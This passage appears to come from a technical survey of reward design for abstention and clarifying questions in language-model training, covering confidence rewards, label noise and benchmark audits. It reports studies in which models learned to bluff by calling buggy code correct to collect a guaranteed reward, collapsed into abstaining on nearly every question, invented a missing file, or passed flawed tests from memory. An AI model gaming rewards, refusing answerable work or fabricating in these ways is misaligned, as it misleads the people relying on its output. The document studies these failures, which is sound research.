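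These experiments are good evidence that the collapse can happen in a real language model, and the control makes the explanation convincing. They are weaker evidence of how often it would happen in practice. Che and colleagues designed the question mixture to meet the first condition, and they tested a forced first token, which is simpler than a refusal in ordinary prose. None of the tasks involved code or a request for missing information.

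### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term makes an honest report optimal: if the model is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 earns the most. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence is below it. Every response earns a reward that depends on its correctness, so there is no state in which the model stops producing answers and the signal disappears.

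The weight $\alpha$ has to be above 1. With $\alpha = 0$, a model with perfectly calibrated confidence earns an average reward of $1 - q + q^2$. This is 0.79 at $q = 0.3$ and 0.91 at $q = 0.1$, so on hard questions the model could earn more by answering badly and honestly reporting low confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, the value in the experiments, the average rewards are 1.39 and 1.11, so the better answer earns more.

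On the 1.5B model, this raised the share of questions answered after thresholding from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05. In both cases, a simple linear classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity. It is still unknown whether the method works when the model has to state its confidence in words.

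A model could be trained on labels to report the probability that a task is underspecified, and the developer could compare that with the break-even probability at deployment. Confidence in the answer is the wrong quantity for this comparison, because a missing increment and a hard scheduling problem can both lower it. Estimating the probability of underspecification would follow Elkan's advice to estimate probabilities first and apply costs afterwards. Che and colleagues did not test this extension of the proposal, and the model would still need separate training on what to ask.

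### Which conditions a two-sided reward changes

Che and colleagues analyse a reward that never penalises abstaining. The following is an inference from their conditions and the break-even formula, not a result they prove.

A two-sided reward mainly changes the first condition. The share of underspecified tasks must be above the break-even value for the average push to be toward asking. On the evenly split training set from earlier, a penalty of 1 is enough to switch the average push from asking to answering.

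The other two conditions stay the same, since asking is still an action and the model still uses shared parameters to decide. $\sigma'(v)$ is also small at both ends. If the average push is toward answering and the model can't yet tell the two kinds of task apart, it could drift toward never asking and stay there for the same reason that Che and colleagues' models stayed silent. Models that already guess on most underspecified tasks start training close to never asking.

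Normalization also limits how much a designer can discourage asking by raising the charge. In an earlier example, matching a training set to a deployment with fewer underspecified tasks required a charge of 15.4, which set the break-even probability at 94%. But after normalization, the advantage of a lone question in a group of eight can't fall below −2.65, however large the charge. If a lone question on an underspecified task gets +2.65, asking is reinforced on average once the probability of a gap is above roughly 50%. Methods that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, such as *SWE-Master*'s, preserve the difference between a charge of 1 and a charge of 15.

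### A related experiment with buggy Python programs

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained code models in a similar setup. The setup rewards bug reports rather than requests for missing information, but the model still has to choose between two responses, each right on only one kind of task.

The model gets a specification and a Python function and must classify the function as correct or buggy. Half the functions are correct, and half contain a single small change that makes them fail a test. For example, a function for the $n$-th term of an arithmetic progression might multiply the step by $n-2$ instead of $n-1$. To report a bug, the model must supply an input on which the function fails. A checker then runs the correct and buggy versions on that input. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and $n=5$, the correct version returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7.

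The model gets a reward of $b = 0.3$ for saying "correct" about any program, $r$ for a bug report that passes the check, and 0 for one that fails. It can therefore always get 0.3 by bluffing, which here means saying "correct" about a buggy program. This flaw is deliberate and imitates a situation in which tests miss the bug.

If the model's bug reports on buggy programs are valid with probability $p$, reporting earns $pr$ on average and bluffing earns $b$. By this simple prediction, honest reporting should survive when $pr/b > 1$. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of the two models, had $p = 0.735$ before reinforcement learning, so $r$ would have to be above about 0.41 for honest reporting to survive.

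The correct programs complicate this. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to give it also makes it more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that a training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate of bug reports, weighted toward programs the model is undecided about. The term $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct programs. It is larger when the model is undecided about many correct programs, and when an update on a correct program greatly changes the model's verdict on buggy ones. The derivation is an approximation that assumes small steps and replaces each program's effect on every other program with an average.

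On both code models, $1+\kappa$ corresponds to a $pr/b$ of about 2.1 at the start of training. As training settles the verdicts on correct programs, $\kappa$ falls. A run with $pr/b$ between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and then recover, if the model is still reporting some bugs by then.

A high enough reward for reporting bugs in buggy programs should also cause errors in the other direction, because it makes the model more likely to report bugs in correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements on the starting models to predict that this effect would outweigh the opposing one above a $pr/b$ of about 2.2. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, at the end of training.

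| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs reported as buggy (Qwen, Phi) | Correct programs accepted as correct (Qwen, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, 49% | 97%, 94% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of bugs reported fell at first to 0% for Qwen and 7% for Phi, and it was still recovering when the runs ended. At a ratio of 3, the models found most of the bugs but rejected about half of the correct programs. The pattern fits the predictions, although each row has only one run per model and no run tested a ratio between 2 and 3.

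Another run trained Qwen only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. The initial fall disappeared, and the model reported 92% of bugs at step 10, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. By step 30, however, it accepted none of the correct programs.

If the decision to ask is shared across tasks in the same way, a model trained only on underspecified tasks would probably learn to ask about everything. If the training set also includes fully specified tasks, a large reward for needed questions could make needless questions more common until the model learns to tell the two kinds of task apart. Both predictions are inferences. A two-sided reward checks questions and answers against labels on both kinds of task, so it has no equivalent of the bluff that is always rewarded.

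### Paying generously and then cutting the payment

The success rate $p$ can also change during training. If the reward comes from a real check, the model gets better at writing valid reports, which can make honesty worthwhile even when $pr/b$ starts slightly below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which honest attempts must improve enough before they disappear from the training groups.

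They tested it on a logic task called Datalog, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earns a reward for claiming that a statement follows without having to prove it, but to show that a statement doesn't follow, it must list everything that does. As a control, they replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. At $pr/b = 0.95$, all four runs with the real check recovered and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of the statements that didn't follow. All four lottery runs collapsed to 1% or less. The average reward was the same at the start, so the difference came from what the model learned from the check.

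This suggests training first at a high ratio, so that the model's success rate rises and its verdicts settle. Once the improved rate $p_t$ satisfies $p_t r/b > 1$, the developer can lower the reward to a level that would have made the original model collapse.

On a harder version of the logic task, training at the lower reward from the start reduced honesty to 4–15% in three runs, before it recovered to 20–47% by the end. Bottman and Oblomkov then tried the same lower reward on a model they had first trained to produce valid proofs and lists, which had raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. In three runs that all started from this improved model, honesty stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78–82%. They did not test the schedule on the Python task.

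For asking, the nearest equivalent would be to start with a high reward for needed questions and reduce it once the model asks well. It is unclear whether this would work, because the generous phase in the Datalog task helps by improving a skill that the checker measures. A reward that only compares a question with a label would not necessarily improve the question itself.

The collapsed models still internally distinguished statements that followed from the rules from those that didn't, even though their answers no longer showed it. Before training the model on an easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to its internal activity to detect this distinction. Applied unchanged to ten collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a random pair of statements correctly 92–99% of the time. A code model that never asks might also retain some internal signal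 that information is missing, but this experiment does not test that.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested abstention on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Every problem had a known answer, so there was no class of problems on which abstaining was right. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 70% of the time when it answered, which by Chow's rule gives a break-even penalty for errors of 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model ended both runs abstaining on at least 99% of held-out problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose quickly enough to make answering worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that whether accuracy rises quickly enough, before the model learns to abstain on everything, could also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstained heavily and then recovered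 under one penalty, but abstained on everything under a harsher one.

### Setting the payment from the group's success rate

*TIAR* adjusts the incentive to abstain separately for each question, using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. It starts from the fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and computes the normal advantages. It then calculates the success rate among the responses that attempted an answer,

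$$\hat p = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}},$$

and adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

Suppose one of eight responses is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The right response has a normal advantage of +2.12, each wrong one has −0.71, and each abstention has +0.71. Because $\hat p$ is 1/6, each abstention gets a further +0.67, for a total of about +1.37. If five were right and one wrong, each abstention would start at −0.71 and end at about −1.37.

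A simpler design would put $1-2\hat p$ into the reward before computing advantages. In the hard example, this would raise the group's mean and reduce the advantage of the only right answer from 2.12 to 1.54, so training would reinforce that answer less. *TIAR* reports that this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points relative to the fixed rewards and raised the abstention score by only 0.15. Adding the adjustment after normalization leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged.

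*TIAR* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions, all with known answers, and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that includes questions with false premises or missing context. It scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Llama had a higher F1 with *TIAR*'s method than with the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% and 72.7%).

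The gains are small and the evidence for them is weak. On maths problems with missing information, F1 rose from 92.9 to 94.0 for Qwen but fell from 78.9 to 77.6 for Llama. The paper claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but it counts a category if either model came first or tied for first. Llama led or tied in two categories and Qwen in three. Each result comes from a single training run. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave clearly worse results on several datasets than omitting it or using it in full, which is hard to explain and could be chance variation between runs.

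*TIAR* also doesn't correct a complete collapse into abstention. If all eight responses abstain, there are no attempts from which to calculate $\hat p$, so it makes no adjustment. Che and colleagues note that *TIAR* uses an error penalty of 1, where Chow's threshold is already one half and normalization doesn't change it. They also suggest that *TIAR*'s training questions may not have met their own condition that answering everything loses reward.

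For code, the larger difficulty is that $\hat p$ measures how often attempts succeed, whatever the reason. If five of seven guesses at `incr_list` match the tests, *TIAR* lowers the advantage of the one question by 0.43. If seven attempts at a complete but hard scheduling problem all fail, *TIAR* raises the advantage of a needless question by 1. A two-sided reward should raise the advantage in the first case and lower it in the second.

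## Studies of task labels: how to know that a coding task is underspecified

A two-sided reward requires each training task to be labeled as complete or underspecified. Developers can make underspecified tasks by deleting information from complete ones, run programs to see whether a missing detail affects the result, or have people review each task. All three methods mislabel some tasks, which changes what the model learns from the reward.

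### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a question earns 1 on a task labelled underspecified and −1 on a task labelled complete. If 20% of the underspecified tasks carry the wrong label, the average reward for rightly asking is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

Each wrong label changes the reward for rightly asking from 1 to −1, so the average reward falls by twice the error rate. At an error rate of 50%, rightly asking gets an average reward of 0, the same as a guess that gets no reward.

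With a pass rate of 0.8 on complete tasks and no reward for guesses, the break-even probability also moves from 0.64 to 0.75, so a model that estimates a 70% chance of a gap should now guess instead of asking.

Errors in the other direction encourage needless questions. If 20% of the complete tasks are labelled "underspecified", the average penalty for a needless question falls from 1 to 0.6. The average reward for answering also falls, from 0.8 to 0.64, because correct answers to the mislabelled tasks earn no reward. The break-even probability drops to 0.55. With both kinds of error at 20%, the break-even probability is 0.67, close to its original value, but the difference in reward between the right and wrong choice is about a third smaller on both kinds of task.

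GRPO's normalization doesn't correct for wrong labels. When only one response in a group asks a question, a wrong label changes that response's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65. With 20% of the labels wrong, its average advantage is 1.59, again 60% of what it would be with correct labels.

These averages assume that the labelling errors are random. If a labelling method misses every task with one kind of gap, such as an unstated output format, the model loses 1 every time it asks about formats. It could learn never to ask about them, even if such tasks are only a small part of the training set.

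### Deleting information from complete tasks

Deleting information from a task seems to produce a label without extra work, since the developer knows what is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for this at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and benchmarks. They applied it to three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repository issues; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office tasks at a software company; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools. From SWE-Bench Pro, they took only tasks that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three attempts, so that later failures would be more likely to come from the missing information.

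The pipeline first has a language model split the task statement into segments, each containing one piece of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. The model scores each segment as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could recover it). The segment's priority is

$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

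A required output filename that appears nowhere else has a priority of 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5, so its priority is at most 0.5.

Next, the pipeline removes one or two segments. In one task, the agent must colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre the values in their cells. After deletion, the agent must still change the header colour but isn't given a colour. The pipeline can also substitute vague ("a specific shade of blue") or generic ("an appropriate color") wording, but the 285 published tasks use deletion.

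Finally, agents attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues classify the task by how often the agents succeed and whether all attempts end in the same state, with the same checks passed and failed. The table gives the classes, the results for all 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, and the mix that Pu and colleagues selected from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Class | What happens in the attempts | TheAgentCompany candidates | Selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks |
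|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None succeeds | 146 | 31 |
| Divergent | Some succeed, and the end states differ | 54 | 34 |
| Benign | All reach the same successful state | 15 | 35 |
| New task | All reach the same end state, which fails the original checks but completes the task as now worded | 18 | Excluded |

The last class covers deletions that leave a different but complete request. Removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which needs no clarification. A judge model labels these cases.

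A developer who labelled all 233 candidates underspecified would therefore have included 18 new tasks and 69 tasks that an agent could still solve at least some of the time. Of the 285 published tasks, 121 are outcome-critical.

### Why a deleted fact may not be missing

Deleting the increment from a request for `incr_list` makes the task underspecified only if the agent can't find the increment elsewhere in the repository. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline edits only the prompt and that agents may recover missing facts from the environment, so they classify tasks by running agents on them.

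Those runs record whether an agent succeeded, but not how it obtained the missing fact. The task is fully specified if the agent found the increment in the repository, but still underspecified if it happened to guess 1. The agent may also have remembered the original code from training, since many benchmark repositories are public. To separate these cases, a developer would have to check whether the agent read the fact before using it.

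The labels also depend on which agent makes the attempts. On the 31 outcome-critical tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three attempts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and benign task, which suggests that its runs determined the classes. On MCP-Atlas, the equivalent label depended much less on the agent, and all five models solved between 8% and 14% of the outcome-critical tasks.

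Making only a few attempts per task also makes the label noisy. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row 34% of the time, so chance alone could make the task look outcome-critical. When GPT-5.2 could question a simulated user, its success rate on the 31 tasks rose from 0% to 71%, almost equal to its 72% on the original versions. This is better evidence than the failures alone that missing information caused them.

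Another approach is to remove the fact from the environment as well. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) deleted every fact a repository task required, including the file that held them. In 46 runs across six combinations of model and coding tool, the agent reported being blocked 17 times, carried on 26 times and invented the missing file 3 times. Deleting the facts gives a more reliable label, although real repositories rarely lack the required information so completely.

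Deletion can also make the wording odd. After the pipeline removed "horizontally centered", the spreadsheet task included an instruction to make sure that "all cell values are in their cells". A model trained on such sentences might learn to ask when the wording is odd, and then miss gaps in fluent requests. Agents seem to find vague wording harder to notice than deletion. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the office tasks after details were deleted, but only 19% after they were replaced with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make confident assumptions, while a complete deletion may help them see that something is missing.

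### Which models asked too much

GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than the other models on the *LHAW* tasks. It used the question tool in 81% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, where the other models' rates ranged from 0% to 12%. Its rate was 87% on TheAgentCompany and 97% on MCP-Atlas. A judge model found excessive questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8–22% for the other four models.

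The classes help estimate how many of GPT-5.2's questions were unnecessary. Only 31% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts were on outcome-critical tasks, so even if it asked a question in all of those, at least half of all its attempts included a question about a task it had solved at least once without asking. Some of these questions may still have been useful, because the reply can help the model solve a divergent task reliably instead of occasionally.

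GPT-5.2 asked often on the coding tasks, and this helped: access to the user raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%. On MCP-Atlas, both models gained 32 percentage points, but Sonnet gained more per question (0.17 points, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2).

Pu and colleagues probably raised these rates by warning the agents that the task might be missing critical information and telling them to use the tool to request it. Sonnet also asked more questions when they told it the user was waiting to answer than when they told it the user was busy and not to be disturbed (266 versus 124 in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas).

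### Running programs under different answers

A missing detail matters only if it changes what the program should do. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose which questions a coding agent should ask. The method involves no training, and its central check could also help label tasks.

A language model first proposes many questions about a task, then writes two plausible answers to each. The method discards a question if it doesn't concern required behaviour or if the task statement already settles it. To discard a question as settled, the model must cite the text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

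For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It also writes at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. The method runs all six programs on these inputs and treats an output as stable when at least two of the three programs in a set produce it. It keeps the question if the two sets have different stable outputs on at least one input.

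For `incr_list`, the answers might be "add 1" and "add 5". On the input `[1, 2, 3]`, programs for the first answer return `[2, 3, 4]` and programs for the second return `[6, 7, 8]`, so the question is kept. A question about the loop variable's name is discarded because the name doesn't affect the output.

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, also runs programs, but it generates them all from the same task statement and asks a question when their outputs differ. On a difficult task, the outputs may differ because some of the programs contain bugs. ClarifyGPT can therefore treat a hard task as underspecified, as confidence-based abstention does. *CONTRA* reduces this problem by changing one answer at a time and requiring agreement within each set.

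Fang and colleagues tested the method on *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which another team led by Fang had built from short programming problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three facts from each of 419 problems. For every deletion, they recorded a key question and its answer, and checked that the remaining text didn't reliably settle the question. This is easier to check than in a repository task, because the model has only the problem statement.

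Precision is the share of a method's questions that match a key question it hasn't already asked. The total includes questions about 80 complete problems, and these questions can never match. Recall is the share of key questions that the method asks, and F1 combines precision and recall. The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) gives more credit for asking key questions early. A match on turn $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the score, which is then divided by the highest possible score. If a problem has one key question, asking it first scores 1 and asking it third scores 0.5.

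The table shows averages over four models, with at most five questions per problem. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that checks whether the first agent should ask.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| *CONTRA* | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 38.3% |

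*CONTRA* did best on every measure but still missed 62% of the key questions. Its effect on the finished code was small. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs passed the tests, compared with 62.5% under direct prompting and 64.0% under ClarifyGPT.

With GPT-5-mini, the execution check raised precision from 28.0% to 36.2% but lowered recall from 38.9% to 34.6%, so it also removed some good questions. This can happen when none of the inputs expose a difference between the programs. For example, a program that adds 1 to each number in a list and a program that adds 5 return the same result for an empty list. Fang and colleagues note that failing the check doesn't prove that two answers lead to the same behaviour.

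Passing the check is therefore stronger evidence that a task is underspecified than failing it is that the task is complete. A separate comparison using Qwen3.8-27B suggests that the full *CONTRA* method rarely asks questions when nothing is missing. It asked questions on four of the 80 complete problems (5%), the same rate as the coding agent Claude Code, while the agent OpenHands did so on 32.5%. But *CONTRA*'s recall with this model was only 21%, so treating every task without a question as complete would mislabel many underspecified ones.

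Users also may not care about a difference in behaviour. Fang and colleagues adapted the method to review code changes in real repositories, where it listed 262 decisions across 40 small tasks. The list covered implementation choices, changes beyond the request and work left undone. Yet 20 of the 40 tasks were fully specified according to the team's manually reviewed labels. A developer who treated every open choice as a gap would label far more tasks as underspecified.

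### What human reviewers found in SWE-bench

People can judge whether information missing from a task matters, but they disagree and miss things. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue statement was, and separately for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each scale and removed any task rated 2 or higher on either.

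The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified statements and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of tasks, including some with other problems, and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. In one rejected task, the issue reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored its `copy` argument. The tests required a deprecation warning whose exact wording the maintainers chose only after the issue was written.

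OpenAI acknowledged that this filter was probably too strict. If each reviewer wrongly flagged a sound task 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would flag it 27% of the time. Such an error only removes a usable task from a benchmark, but if a developer used the same flags as labels for a two-sided reward, it would lead training to reward the model for asking a needless question.

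Some flawed tasks also passed the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Because OpenAI selected tasks that a model struggled with, this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

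In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the issue. One issue in the pylint project was a request for Python type hints in diagrams, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the issue described. One task in the SymPy project described a missing root in the results of `nthroot_mod`, but its tests also covered two other issues with that function.

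These tasks are underspecified because they lack the information needed to pass the tests, but they had passed human review, so a developer would naturally label them complete. With that label, a two-sided reward would give a model −1 for asking about the SymPy task and 0 for correctly fixing the problem it describes.

Developers should not relabel every such task as underspecified. The SymPy task leaves out requirements that a user could supply, so a question about the scope of the fix makes sense. In the pylint task, the name `get_annotation` matters only to the tests, and a user who wants better diagrams probably couldn't answer a question about it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) bases its reward for questions partly on whether a user could realistically answer them. For tasks like the pylint one, developers should rewrite the tests or drop the task.

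The audit also found that models can pass flawed tests from memory. One Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A method that labels tasks by whether agents succeed could therefore classify the omission as harmless, even though a model that didn't remember the parameter would need to ask.

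SWE-Bench Pro, the source of the coding tasks in *LHAW*, has similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. Agents with access to each repository then checked whether nearby code resolved the apparent gaps, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. *LHAW* used only original tasks that three models had solved, which should have removed many of these, but not the ones that the models solved from memory.

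### Cheaper reviews and combined checks

Human review costs about $100 and takes about an hour per task, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026). The paper proposes checking tasks with a language model that is given written lessons from earlier human labels. This system, ExLabel, wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear task statements and 15.1% of adequate test suites. These rates come from tasks on which all the human annotators agreed, so they probably understate the error rates on borderline cases.

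Even a low error rate matters when most tasks are complete. In a set of 900 complete and 100 underspecified tasks, a system that mislabels 3.3% of the complete tasks as underspecified would mislabel about 30. If it also correctly labeled 80 of the 100 underspecified tasks, about 27% of the tasks on which the model is rewarded for asking would be complete.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) combines deleting information, running models on the tasks and human review. Annotators remove or obscure three to five facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and the agent must not be able to find the missing information elsewhere. A task qualifies only if reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passes it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. The second condition excludes tasks that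 models fail simply because they are too hard. Each task also goes through five or six rounds of human checks.

Trinh and colleagues also found that many gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A reviewer who reads only the description could therefore miss gaps that an agent would find, and could also flag gaps that the agent could fill with information from the environment.

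## Training experiments on mathematics and search tasks

Most experiments that train models on both complete and underspecified prompts use maths problems, sometimes mixed with factual questions. This is probably because maths problems are easier to label as complete or underspecified than repository tasks. If a developer deletes a necessary number from a maths problem, the model has no files to search for it.

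In one problem from *Abstain-R1*, the task is to find $x^2 + y$, given that $x$ is positive and $\cos(\arctan x) = x$. The equation fixes $x^2$ at about 0.62, but the problem doesn't define $y$. A model that writes only "I don't know" is right to abstain but doesn't tell the user what is missing. A model that requests more information about $x$ also abstains, but it doesn't need that information.

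*Abstain-R1* and Judge-Then-Solve both reward needed abstention and penalize needless abstention. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACA-RL, which gives different rewards for different responses to an underspecified problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURE, which also rewards the model for stopping soon after it notices a gap. The table omits separate rewards for format and consistency.

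| Reward | Underspecified: names the gap or asks | Underspecified: only abstains | Underspecified: answers | Complete: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstain-R1* | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ACA-RL | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 for a conditional answer, −0.3 for a stated assumption, −1 for a silent guess | No charge specified |
| SURE | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

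### What the charge for needless abstention changed

*Abstain-R1* started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In a supervised stage, the model imitated 4,600 responses generated by DeepSeek-V3. When a question was unanswerable, the response abstained and identified what was missing. The model then trained with GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

On an unanswerable problem, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for writing "I don't know" in a box. A separate verifier model then compares the gap the first model identified with a reference explanation, and a match adds 0.7. On an answerable problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

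Splitting the reward creates two break-even probabilities for abstaining. If a model passes 60% of answerable problems, abstaining is worthwhile when the chance of a gap in the problem is above 62% and the model can name the gap correctly. If it can't name the gap, the chance must be above 84%. A model that suspects a gap but can't identify it should therefore usually answer.

The table gives results on about 2,900 test questions from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects.

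| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Both stages, no charge | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Both stages, charge of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
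| Both stages, charge of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

A charge of 1 reduced needless abstention from 36.2% to 20.4%, but it also reduced needed abstention from 82.4% to 68.1%. The break-even formula predicts both declines. It doesn't predict that needed abstention would be four percentage points higher with a charge of 1 than with a charge of 0.5, though that difference could be chance.

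*Abstain-R1* describes performance on answerable questions as preserved, which is true relative to the starting model. The last row gives a more demanding comparison, in which training without unanswerable problems produced 67.5% right answers, about 10 points more than the two-sided reward. The loss comes from needless abstention, not from worse reasoning. When the model trained with the two-sided reward did answer, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for the model trained without unanswerable problems, which almost never abstained.

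The model learned to identify missing information mainly from the supervised examples. Without them, it still abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning, but it correctly identified what was missing on only 8.5%. Removing the reward for identifying the missing information had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate from 55.1% to 50.2%. The starting model identified it correctly less than 1% of the time, so reinforcement learning alone had few correct answers to reinforce.

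More imitation training did not fully replace the reward. A version of the model also trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3's responses to the reinforcement learning problems identified what was missing in 63.6% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell to 47.1%.

### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

A model can fail to abstain even when its reasoning mentions that information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* used a judge model to check the reasoning of two larger models for such mentions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned the missing information on 45.3% of underspecified problems but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%.

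Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to review what a problem provides, check whether this is enough to solve it, and write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it starts solving. If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

The model gets a consistency reward of 1 for acting on its own judgment of whether a question is answerable. It earns this by writing "unanswerable" and abstaining, or by writing "answerable" and giving any answer, right or wrong. Because both choices can earn the reward, it doesn't change the break-even probability.

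The reward also includes a term between -0.1 and 0.1 that applies only to failures. A guess on an underspecified problem scores slightly higher if it is short, and a wrong answer to a complete problem scores slightly higher if it is long. When all eight guesses in a group otherwise score the same, GRPO's normalization turns this small term into a strong push toward shorter guesses.

Each model was first fine-tuned on 1,091 supervised examples of the format, then trained with GRPO for 300 or 400 steps on a mostly mathematical dataset. The comparison runs used only the four payoffs, without the supervised stage or the written judgment. Another baseline prompted the untrained model to check for missing information before answering. The test problems included mathematics, history, science and medicine.

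| Model | Method | Underspecified: abstained | Complete: answered | Complete: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | Before training | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
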